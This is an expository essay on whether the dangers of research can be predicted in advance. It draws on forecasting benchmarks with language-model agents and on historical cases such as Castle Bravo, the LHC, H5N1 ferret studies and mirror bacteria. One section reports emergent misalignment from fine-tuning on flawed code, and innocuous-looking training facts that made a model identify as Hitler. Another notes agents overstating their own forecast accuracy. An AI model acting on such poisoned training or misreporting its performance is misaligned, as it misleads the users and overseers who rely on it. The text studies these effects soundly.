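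Small experiments can mislead, though. A large stack of damp hay can catch fire by itself because microbes in it give off heat, while a handful of the same hay stays cool. A stack that is twice as long, wide and high produces about eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface to lose it through. Someone who tested only handfuls would think the hay was safe, but knowing how heat scales with size would let them foresee the fire without a full-scale test.

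Zenil and colleagues applied similar reasoning to programs when they used a machine's known results to fill in missing ones. If a machine returns 3, 6, 9 and 12, then nothing within the time limit, then 18, the missing number is probably 15. As with the hay, the guess depends on the assumption that the same rule holds throughout.

Having several routes helps most with accident hazard, because researchers can choose the safest. It helps less with knowledge hazard, because every route that works leads to the same knowledge. Extra routes also make a funder's refusal of an experiment less effective, since another group may still learn the fact from theory or observation.

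### Researchers look for surprises

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply to the results about typical programs that researchers don't choose their questions at random. They look for results that nobody expects, and so do funders and journals. Researchers may therefore concentrate on the cases where prediction fails, even if those cases are rare overall.

Suppose that only one question in 1,000 is unpredictable, but researchers are 500 times as likely to choose an unpredictable question as any given predictable one. Then about a third of the questions they choose, 500/(500 + 999), will be unpredictable.

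The work on typical programs supports this reply. Valmari says that one cannot infer from the easy cases in his blank-space language how hard it is to check interesting programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov similarly remark that if C++ texts with errors that prevent them from running counted as programs, almost every program would be trivial, and everything interesting would happen in a vanishing share of cases.

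The reply is a good answer to anyone who infers from random programs that research is mostly predictable. It does not justify the claim that only doing the research can reveal its dangers, because a surprising result need not be dangerous. A zoologist may be surprised by how a snail finds its way home, yet a reviewer could have been confident beforehand that the answer would hurt nobody. Predicting whether a result will be dangerous requires less detail than predicting the result itself, so it can be easy even when the result is hard to foresee.

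Researchers also prefer questions that they think they can answer. Wolfram's view that scientists mostly study the predictable aspects of irreducible systems suggests that this preference is strong. The preference works against their taste for surprise, and the theory of computation can't show which matters more.

The reply is strongest where researchers look for surprises close to a known danger, such as new abilities in a lethal virus. A reviewer of such work would do better to look at how earlier projects of the same kind turned out, because neither random programs nor research in general is a fair comparison.

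The argument assumes that research is like a program (1), that danger is like a behavioural property (2), and that no general or faster method of predicting danger exists (3). It concludes that the only way to find out whether a line of research is dangerous is to pursue it (4). The table shows how each difference between research and a program affects the argument.

| Difference | Effect on prediction | Effect on the argument |
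|---|---|---|
| A research plan leaves out inputs that nature supplies | Harder, although safeguards that work for any input limit accident hazard | Weakens 1, because the missing information is a different problem from undecidability |
| The theorems concern the worst case | Easier if hard cases are rare among the questions researchers choose, which random programs can't show | 3 can be true while reviewers are usually right |
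| A decision can use probabilities | Easier where there is a record of similar cases, but of little help when even a tiny chance of harm is too much | 4 doesn't follow from 3 if good odds are enough |
| Danger depends on cost, defences and access | Harder, because the reviewer has to forecast these too | 2 fails for knowledge hazard, and 4 is doubtful because finishing the work may not reveal the danger |
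| People can learn a fact about nature in several ways | Easier for accident hazard, but every route leads to the same hazardous knowledge | 4 fails wherever theory, observation or a smaller experiment gives the answer |

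## How well experimental results are predicted before the experiment is run

Researchers can measure how accurate forecasts of research are by asking forecasters to predict experimental results they haven't seen, then comparing the predictions with the results. If forecasters reliably beat chance, some information about the results was available beforehand.

Most recent tests use language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, because they can make thousands of predictions for little money. But the published results may be in a model's training data, so the reliability of these tests depends on how well they guard against this.

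### Laboratory experiments

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 116 tasks built from real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Each task describes a group of experiments that differ in some respect, such as the base added to a reaction, and the forecaster ranks them by a measured outcome, such as the yield. The forecasters were language models that could search the web, install software and run calculations for up to eight hours.

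The score is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank, and n is the number of experiments, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. With four experiments, a ranking that swaps only the top two scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

One hundred of the tasks come from papers published in 2025 and 2026. Tu and colleagues removed identifying details, kept the results on a separate grading system and forbade the agents to look up the source. They recorded the agents' web use but did not block it, and in 110 of 1,300 runs a tool returned information identifying the source paper. Those runs scored 0.053 higher on average, which may be due to chance. The other 16 tasks avoid this problem because they use unpublished experiments.

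Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had the best average score on the published experiments, 0.478 (95% confidence interval 0.395 to 0.564). Submitting the experiments in the order listed scores 0.030. The agents were compared with simple rules like this one and with random rankings, not with human specialists. Across all the agents, the median run put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

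Opus 5.5's score covers only 44 of the 100 tasks, mostly in materials science. A safety filter for biological risk stopped it on nearly all the others, including every task in medicine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 at medium effort and scored 0.431 (0.373 to 0.486), so its score is the better guide to performance in biology and medicine.

On the unpublished experiments, twelve of the thirteen agents did significantly better than random, but their success depended heavily on the question. Every agent scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking battery electrolytes by how well they conduct, but scores fell between −0.55 and 0.07 when the agents ranked the same kind of electrolytes by the range of voltages they withstand. A reviewer who knew only an agent's average score would trust it too little on conductivity and far too much on voltage.

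These scores don't show how predictable laboratory research is in general. Tu and colleagues left out series that simply follow a trend, which are easy to predict, and near-ties, which are almost impossible to predict. They also chose most of the published tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's performance in a pilot. As with random programs, the result depends on the sampling method.

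GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long at maximum effort as at medium effort but did not score measurably higher. The agents mainly struggled to choose what to compute. In one task, all thirteen agents used quantum-chemical calculations to rank eight light-emitting compounds by how efficiently they fluoresce. Five runs based their rankings on the ways an excited molecule loses its energy and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four runs based theirs mainly on the strength of the light-emitting transition and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. These results suggest that a lack of computing time did not limit these forecasts, but they are not evidence against irreducibility, since a full simulation of the chemistry might need vastly more than eight hours on one machine.

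The agents were also poor judges of their own forecasts. In 63 reports they stated the score they expected, which was on average 0.20 higher than the score they got. Their expected and actual scores were barely correlated (0.13). This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to act on probabilities, because a forecaster that is often wrong can still be useful if it is clear when to trust it.

### The noise floor

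*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well language models predict the results of machine-learning experiments, in which researchers change how they train an AI model and measure whether it improves. The language models received a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores, and had to predict the new score. The test covered 1,173 experiments from four research problems. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems themselves and have not released them, so the models could not have read the answers.

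Each prediction's scaled error is the number of points it was off by, divided by the average change between consecutive earlier scores in the series, and capped at 2. If scores had been changing by an average of 4 points per experiment and a prediction was off by 2 points, its scaled error would be 0.5.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new score will equal the last one | 0.608 |
| The new score will equal the best so far | 0.561 |
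| Recent models (half the gap closed) | About 0.41 |
| A forecaster who knows the true average score | At least 0.211 |

The last row is the noise floor. Training a model involves random choices, so the same experiment gives a slightly different score each time. To measure this variation, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with fresh random choices. Even someone who knew every experiment's exact average score would be off by about 0.211, because the description doesn't show how the random choices will affect a particular run. The true floor is probably higher, since they did not count variation in how a programmer carries out the same instructions.

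Part of the 0.41 error comes from chance variation between runs rather than the difficulty of the computation, so the error should be compared with the floor instead of zero. A forecaster can't compute the effect of random choices that nobody has made yet, however fast the computer. These choices are another input that the research plan doesn't list.

Noise also limits what people learn by doing the experiment. Let μ be the average score over many runs, and suppose that each run differs from μ by an independent random amount with variance σ². Someone who knows μ and uses it to predict the next run has an expected squared error of σ². Someone who runs the experiment once and expects the same score again has an expected squared error of

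σ² + σ² = 2σ²,

because both runs are noisy. The typical error is therefore √2, or about 1.41, times as large. If the noise follows a bell curve and we ignore the cap, that is about 0.30 on Jaffe and Sherburn's scale. Running the experiment settles what happened in that run, but anyone who wants to use a finding, harmful or not, needs it to hold in the next run too.

Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human researchers in their wider study measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment.

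Extrapolating from the current trend, Jaffe and Sherburn expect models to close 90% of the gap to the floor by October 2030. This assumes that the trend continues and that their estimate of the floor is correct.

### What past experiments are worth

If missing information limits forecasts more than missing computation does, a record of past experiments should help a lot. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using 2,653 of their own machine-learning experiments in nine settings. Each setting had a particular model, training data, budget and measure of success. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each proposed change would help, and it was not shown the results of the experiments it had to predict.

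Without any records of other experiments, the predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.506 with the measured one across five settings. With records of other experiments from the same setting, the average rose to 0.774, ranging from 0.62 to 0.90 between settings. Two standard statistical methods that used the same records averaged about 0.56 and 0.60. The evaluation divided each setting into records and test cases only once, and did not compare the predictions with those of human researchers.

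Records from other settings helped less. In a second test, also on five settings, they raised the average correlation from 0.628 to 0.729. They also led one of the statistical methods to a badly wrong prediction. That method predicts a result from the most similar past experiments, and a training technique called Muon had brought improvements in several settings, so the method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, with no records, had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

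In one setting, Wang and colleagues also compared the effects of adding records and increasing the model's reasoning effort. Raising the effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648. Adding records at the lowest effort increased it from 0.609 to 0.892.

So a reviewer may gain more from a good archive of earlier projects, including failed ones, than from a more powerful computer.

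### Choosing the better of two ideas

A funder often only needs to know which of two proposals will work better. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of AI research ideas from published papers that had tested both. They trained a language model on 6,000 older pairs and let it search the earlier literature. In each test pair, at least one idea had appeared after the model's original training data ended.

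Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did something similar with public leaderboards. They trained much smaller models on about 10,600 pairs of research ideas from natural language processing. No idea appeared in both the training pairs and the test pairs, but some of the papers might have been in the models' earlier training data. A separate test used other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, and results from 2024 onwards.

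| Test | Pairs | Best trained model | Rough 95% interval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, published ideas | 1,585 | 77.0% | 75–79% | Same model before training: about 52% |
| Wen and colleagues, pairs given to experts | 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% | Experts: 48.9% |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 47–78% | None |
| Mule and colleagues, language processing | 869 | 77.1% | 74–80% | GPT-5: 61.1% |
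| Mule and colleagues, other fields | 705 | 49.1% | 45–53% | GPT-5: 46.0% |

The intervals reflect only the number of pairs. Many pairs share an idea or a paper, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Both groups showed the models every pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Under this rule, random guessing would score 25% if the model guessed afresh each time and 50% if it kept its first choice. The 49.1% score in other fields is therefore either well above chance or no better than chance, depending on how consistent the model is. The test in those fields also included pairs with nearly equal results, which Mule and colleagues had mostly left out of their main test. Some of the drop may therefore come from including these pairs and not from the change of field.

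Wen and colleagues recruited 25 expert researchers and had five judge each pair in their own specialty, taking the majority answer. The experts did no better than chance. But they spent only nine minutes on a typical pair, and the model beat them by only seven answers out of 45, with 29 correct to their 22. The best experts in each specialty scored 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose them by their results on the same pairs, which inflates their score.

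The test on unpublished ideas gives the strongest evidence that the model wasn't relying on leaked results, but it is also the least precise. The model got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Testing one of these ideas took a researcher 103 hours on average, so even a modest forecast could save time by suggesting which to try first, though it would be a poor basis for skipping an experiment when the answer matters.

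### A harmful result that surprised specialists

Developers often train an existing language model further on a narrow task, which they call fine-tuning. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), people expect this to change how the model does that task and little else. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that contradicted this expectation, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. They fine-tuned several models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it, and neither did models fine-tuned on flawed code presented as educational.

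*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) claims that the researchers ran a preregistered survey of AI safety experts, who failed to predict the result. This second source is weak because it doesn't give the number of experts or the odds they chose, and it places the survey before the experiments, which is hard to reconcile with an accidental discovery. A survey held after the discovery but before publication would fit both accounts.

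So it is reasonable to believe that the result surprised specialists, but not to put a number on how unlikely they thought it was. Even exact figures would not show how often experts fail to predict a harmful result, because they would cover only one result, and the researchers presumably asked about it because it had surprised them.

Whether a forecast was wrong also depends on how large an effect must be to count, and researchers still disagree about the size of emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning on sport, medical and financial data with stronger training settings produced misaligned answers 9.5%, 16% and 21.5% of the time. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports rates of 4.5% and 5.9% after fine-tuning on harmless preferences, about as high as the 4% another group found with deliberately misaligned code.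 *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was very sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data, and that the length of the responses largely explained how quickly it appeared to wear off. An expert who had predicted "no broad effect" would be clearly wrong if the threshold were 1% misaligned answers, but arguably right in some of these experiments if it were 10%.

The case gives some support to the view that people must do the research to learn of its dangers. Nobody is known to have predicted this effect, and somebody had to fine-tune a model to find it. An expert might have warned that fine-tuning can have unforeseen side effects, but that is about as useful as warning of "possible unknown injury" from an X-ray tube would have been. But the experiment that revealed the danger was small, and researchers could question the models without releasing them. Once they knew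 of the effect, they could also look for it elsewhere.

Inspecting the materials would not always have been enough to predict the result. An interview page by Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a later experiment in which Owain Evans and his team added 90 innocuous facts about a person's life, such as a favourite soup or composer, to a model's training data. Together the facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the trained model began to identify as him. According to the page, the data would have passed a very thorough safety audit. A reviewer would have had to test the trained model to discover the change.

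### What an average hides about rare dangers

The forecasting tests measured how well people or models predict ordinary results, such as yields and benchmark scores. None measured how well they predict whether a result will be dangerous. If dangerous results are rare, a forecaster can have excellent average accuracy and still miss all of them.

Suppose a funder receives 10,000 proposals, of which 10 are dangerous. A screen catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

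| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | About 500 | About 508 |
| Passed | 2 | About 9,490 | About 9,492 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is a bad way to compare the screen with a reviewer who approves every proposal without reading it. The screen is right about 95% of the time. The reviewer would be right 99.9% of the time but would stop none of the dangerous proposals.

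Only about 1 in 63 flagged proposals is dangerous, so refusing all of them would stop a lot of harmless work. The funder would do better to examine them more closely. At a week per proposal, that would take one person about ten years. Among the proposals that pass, the chance of danger falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700. Whether this improvement is enough depends on how much harm the two missed proposals could do.

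A second screen could check the proposals that passed the first. If it is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first screen's, it will catch an average of 1.6 of the 2 unsafe proposals that the first missed, but it will also flag about 475 more safe ones. However, forecasters' mistakes are often related. In Tu and colleagues' laboratory tasks, the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another and only 0.33 with the measurements. Two screens based on the same assumptions could easily miss the same two proposals.

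The 80% catch rate is also hard to establish. Measuring it requires testing the screen on proposals already known to be dangerous, and there are few of these. If the screen catches 8 out of 10, the 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Adding thousands of safe proposals to the test would make the false-alarm rate more precise but would not narrow this interval. A larger collection of dangerous findings would narrow it, but would also be a knowledge hazard.

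A single catch rate also does not show which dangers get through. Suppose eight of the ten dangerous proposals resemble earlier accidents or weapons, and two involve a danger nobody has thought of, like emergent misalignment before 2025. A screen that recognises every familiar danger and no new one would catch 80%. If the funder moved into a field where most of the dangers were new, the same screen might catch few of them.

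## Hazards that were assessed before the work was done

Tests on yields and benchmark scores reveal little about rare dangers, so evidence about those dangers has to come from individual cases where someone asked beforehand whether a piece of work would do serious harm. The best-known cases come from nuclear weapons, particle physics and biology.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that it might set the air on fire. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they collide hard enough to react. If a bomb heated some air to that point, and the reactions heated the neighbouring air just as much, the burning would spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk.

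In a report dated 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Physicists had already satisfied themselves that it would not before the first bomb exploded in 1945. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, and nobody could simulate the fireball, so the three physicists compared the rate at which reactions would heat the air with the rate at which hot air loses energy as radiation. Wherever they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction and that all the energy stayed where it was released.

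Let G(T) be the exaggerated gain at temperature T, and L(T) a loss that leaves out some of the ways in which hot air cools. The real gain is then at most G(T) and the real loss at least L(T), so the fire must go out if

G(T) < L(T) for every T.

This is a bounding argument, like the one about how far black cells can spread under Rule 30. Predicting the shape of the fireball and the order of the reactions would take an enormous computation, but neither matters if the fireball always loses energy faster than the reactions release it.

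The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though at the most extreme temperatures they were only about 1.6 times as large. Heating enough air to those temperatures would have taken much larger bombs than any then planned, and in so large a volume a further cooling process would have widened the margin. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. Their bound covered only the processes they had thought to include, and they admitted that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility. They also admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

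It also covers only the harm in question. The same report warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

Countries later exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without igniting it. The largest, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, had a yield of 50 megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*.

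### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had to forecast its yield, partly so that the military could decide how far away people needed to be. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the forecast as 6 to 7 megatons, while *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, nearly twice the top of the wider range.

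Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The wind forecast mattered as well as the yield forecast. According to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon*, meteorologists had expected high-altitude winds to carry the fallout away.

About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers expected to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a lot of energy when it fuses. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert. But fast neutrons also turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium, so the bomb had far more fuel than its designers had expected. Ord and colleagues misleadingly describe the neglected process as a decay of lithium-7, which is stable until something hits it. They are right, though, that the designers understood the underlying theory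 but used too narrow a model.

The mistake came from a lack of knowledge, not of computing power, because a calculation that leaves out a reaction gives the wrong yield on even the fastest computer. Physicists could have found the mistake without detonating a bomb, by firing fast neutrons at a small sample of lithium-7 and measuring the result.

The designers might also have avoided trouble by exaggerating the danger, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had done. If they had counted all the lithium as fuel and assumed that the yield was proportional to it, their forecast would have grown by a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5, from 4–8 megatons to 10–20. The actual yield of 15 megatons falls inside that range partly by luck, because real yields don't follow such a simple rule. But planners who took 20 megatons as the ceiling would have had good reason to clear a larger area.

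Underestimating the yield made no difference to the argument about igniting the atmosphere, because that argument held for air heated to any temperature.

### Collisions that nature had already made

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, accelerates protons to almost the speed of light and smashes them together. Before it began operating, some people feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

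Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, argued that nature had already done the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, and some of these collisions are more energetic than any in the LHC. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such particles hit each square centimetre every second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and has existed for about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total is

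5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²².

Over its planned life the LHC would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already carried out the equivalent of at least 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) separately estimated 6 × 10²² collisions for the Earth, which is close enough to the first estimate for an argument with such wide margins.

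If each programme had a chance r of destroying the Earth, the chance of the Earth surviving 100,000 of them would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once r exceeds about 1 in 33,000. The Earth's survival alone therefore does not rule out a risk that few people would accept for the whole planet. The Sun's survival lowers the limit on r to about 3 in a billion, and the survival of countless other stars lowers it much further.

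The other stars also matter because people can only ever find that their own planet has survived, however unlikely its survival was. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case for the earlier collider in New York had overlooked this. Ord and colleagues note that the collider had by then been running for five years with a flawed safety argument. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

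Counting collisions also leaves out the speed of what they produce. A cosmic ray hits an atom that is nearly at rest, so anything new it creates moves very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas two beams that meet head-on can produce something slow enough to stay. For black holes, Ellis and colleagues therefore used several layers of argument.

1. A microscopic black hole should decay almost at once. Physicists broadly agree on this, though no experiment has observed the process directly.
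2. If it were stable, it would probably carry an electric charge. Matter would then slow it down, so black holes made by cosmic rays would have collected inside the Earth and the Sun in their billions, with no visible effect.
3. If it were both stable and uncharged, it could pass through the Earth but not through white dwarfs or neutron stars, which are far denser. Dangerous black holes would have destroyed these stars long ago.

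A black hole would lose its charge through a process that depends on much the same physics as its decay. If physicists are wrong about the decay, which the first layer relies on, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too, and that would make the second layer stronger.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that the 2008 review was presented as an update of a 2003 report but relied on different arguments. The criticism is partly fair, because reviewers who keep a conclusion while changing the reasons for it may have settled on the conclusion first. But the review kept the argument that black holes would decay and added others, which is also what careful people do when an assumption is questioned. CERN's scientific policy committee overstated the result when it called it a proof that excluded any danger.

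The LHC made its first high-energy collisions in 2010 and has done no such harm since, but this adds very little to the earlier evidence from stars.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

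P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is one in ten thousand if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the stated risk, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

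A smaller probability in the report would hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the LHC's safety case, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula lowers the total by only about 1%.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw partly from how often papers are retracted. One study they cite found that journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical articles, but estimated that the rate would be 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher, although physicists may make fewer than biologists.

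Long arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake than short ones. An analysis of strangelets for the New York collider needed about 30 steps and concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%.

An assessment can go wrong in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. More careful arithmetic prevents only mistakes in calculation, such as the one that lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was misjudged because the model was wrong. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was incomplete: he calculated how fast the planet was cooling before anyone knew that radioactivity heats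 it.

The weak point of the formula is P(X | not-A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what this number should be for the LHC. A physicist could fairly object that a slip in a paper about white dwarfs doesn't make black holes any more likely. The number should therefore be roughly the risk we would have assigned without the argument, which is tiny for most experiments. Dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of destroying the world, so it needs no safety report whose flaws we might worry about.

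A second, independent argument can reduce the chance that a safety assessment is wrong. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share a false assumption, the chance that both are flawed is at least 1 in 10,000. A measurement that depends on little theory, such as the age of a star, is therefore often more useful than another long calculation.

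### Influenza in ferrets

Two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, asked whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. By 2011 the virus had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it had rarely passed from person to person. Some virologists took this limited spread as a sign that the virus would never spread easily among people. Others pointed out that earlier pandemic viruses had come at least partly from birds.

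Both groups reported altered viruses that spread between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. At the end of 2011, a US advisory board asked the groups to leave details out of their papers. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and journals published both papers that year.

Supporters of the work said the experiments had settled a real scientific dispute, so the answer could not have been obvious beforehand. Critics replied that an experiment to find out whether a virus can become transmissible will produce a transmissible virus if the answer is yes. These claims are compatible, because researchers can foresee the hazard of an experiment without knowing its result.

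The case is a poor test of anyone's foresight. As far as is known, neither side published odds before the experiments, and people easily convince themselves after a surprising result that they had expected it. The size of the danger is also still unclear. Ferrets are an imperfect guide to people, so the evidence does not establish Wain-Hobson's claim, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, that the two groups turned bird flu into a novel human pathogen. He also reads the US policy of July 2026 as a ban on such experiments.

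The virologists could not have shown beforehand that their work was safe in the way physicists did for the LHC, which repeats collisions that occur at random in nature. Bird flu had infected enormous numbers of birds and some people without starting a pandemic, but the virologists were looking for an outcome that had not yet occurred naturally, and a long natural record sets no useful limit on the risk of an experiment designed to go beyond it.

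### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost exclusively one of them. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. No one has made one, and none has evolved naturally. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once.

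*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that a group writing in *Science* in 1992 warned that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to researchers who hoped to build mirror cells.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a thorough assessment of the hazards of mirror organisms in a *Science* article and a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they relied largely on existing experiments and established principles of biology. Several had once regarded creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds because of their own analysis.

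Part of their reasoning uses a shortcut. A cell made entirely of mirror molecules should work like its natural counterpart, as long as everything it interacts with is mirrored too. Biologists can therefore infer much about how it works internally from the natural cell, without building or simulating the mirror one, as with the colour-swapped Rule 30.

The shortcut no longer works once the mirror cell interacts with ordinary life. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics depend partly on the handedness of their targets' molecules, so the scientists argued that a mirror bacterium might escape all of them. It would find fewer nutrients, but probably enough to grow. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop it. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with engineered safeguards, unless compelling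 evidence emerged that they would not pose extraordinary dangers.

Ireland reports that early computer simulations support the claim about antibiotics, but that it is less certain that mirror bacteria could evade the immune system. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has listed experiments intended to help settle such questions without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror organism.

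A possible flaw in the argument also matters less here than it did for the LHC, because a small doubt about the reasoning can multiply a tiny estimated risk many times over but changes a large one little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe from making mirror bacteria is 20% if the argument is sound and 0.1% if it isn't. Even a 30% chance of a flaw only lowers the overall risk to 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or about 14%.

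Responses to the warning have varied in strength.

- In 2025 participants at a biotechnology conference signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium as a precaution.
- Several American funders said that they would not pay for work aimed at mirror life, while Britain's research funding agency only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
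- In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria.
- The US policy of July 2026 explicitly counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research, as Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports. Infection Control Today gives mid-November 2026 as the date on which it was due to take effect.

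In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. WHO estimates that this ability is at least a decade away, and Ireland estimates 10 to 30 years.

Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report by the research organisation RAND, warns that there are few reliable early signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment first succeeds. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection could show that somebody had made it, but if RAND is right, it might then be too late to contain it.

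Nobody knows yet whether the scientists were right. If people follow their advice and never make a mirror bacterium, nobody will be able to test the prediction directly, and the best evidence will come from experiments that test its assumptions separately.

### Missing knowledge or missing computation

The known mistakes in these cases did not come from computational irreducibility. The Castle Bravo forecast and the safety case for the New York collider each left out something that more computing power would not have supplied. The arguments about the atmosphere and the LHC succeeded without a detailed simulation.

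The ferret experiments are the best candidate for irreducibility, since a virus's ability to spread depends on many interactions inside and outside the body. But virologists also lacked much of the knowledge they would have needed to begin calculating that ability, including which features of a virus matter most for its spread. The case therefore can't show whether a shortcut would exist for someone who had that knowledge.

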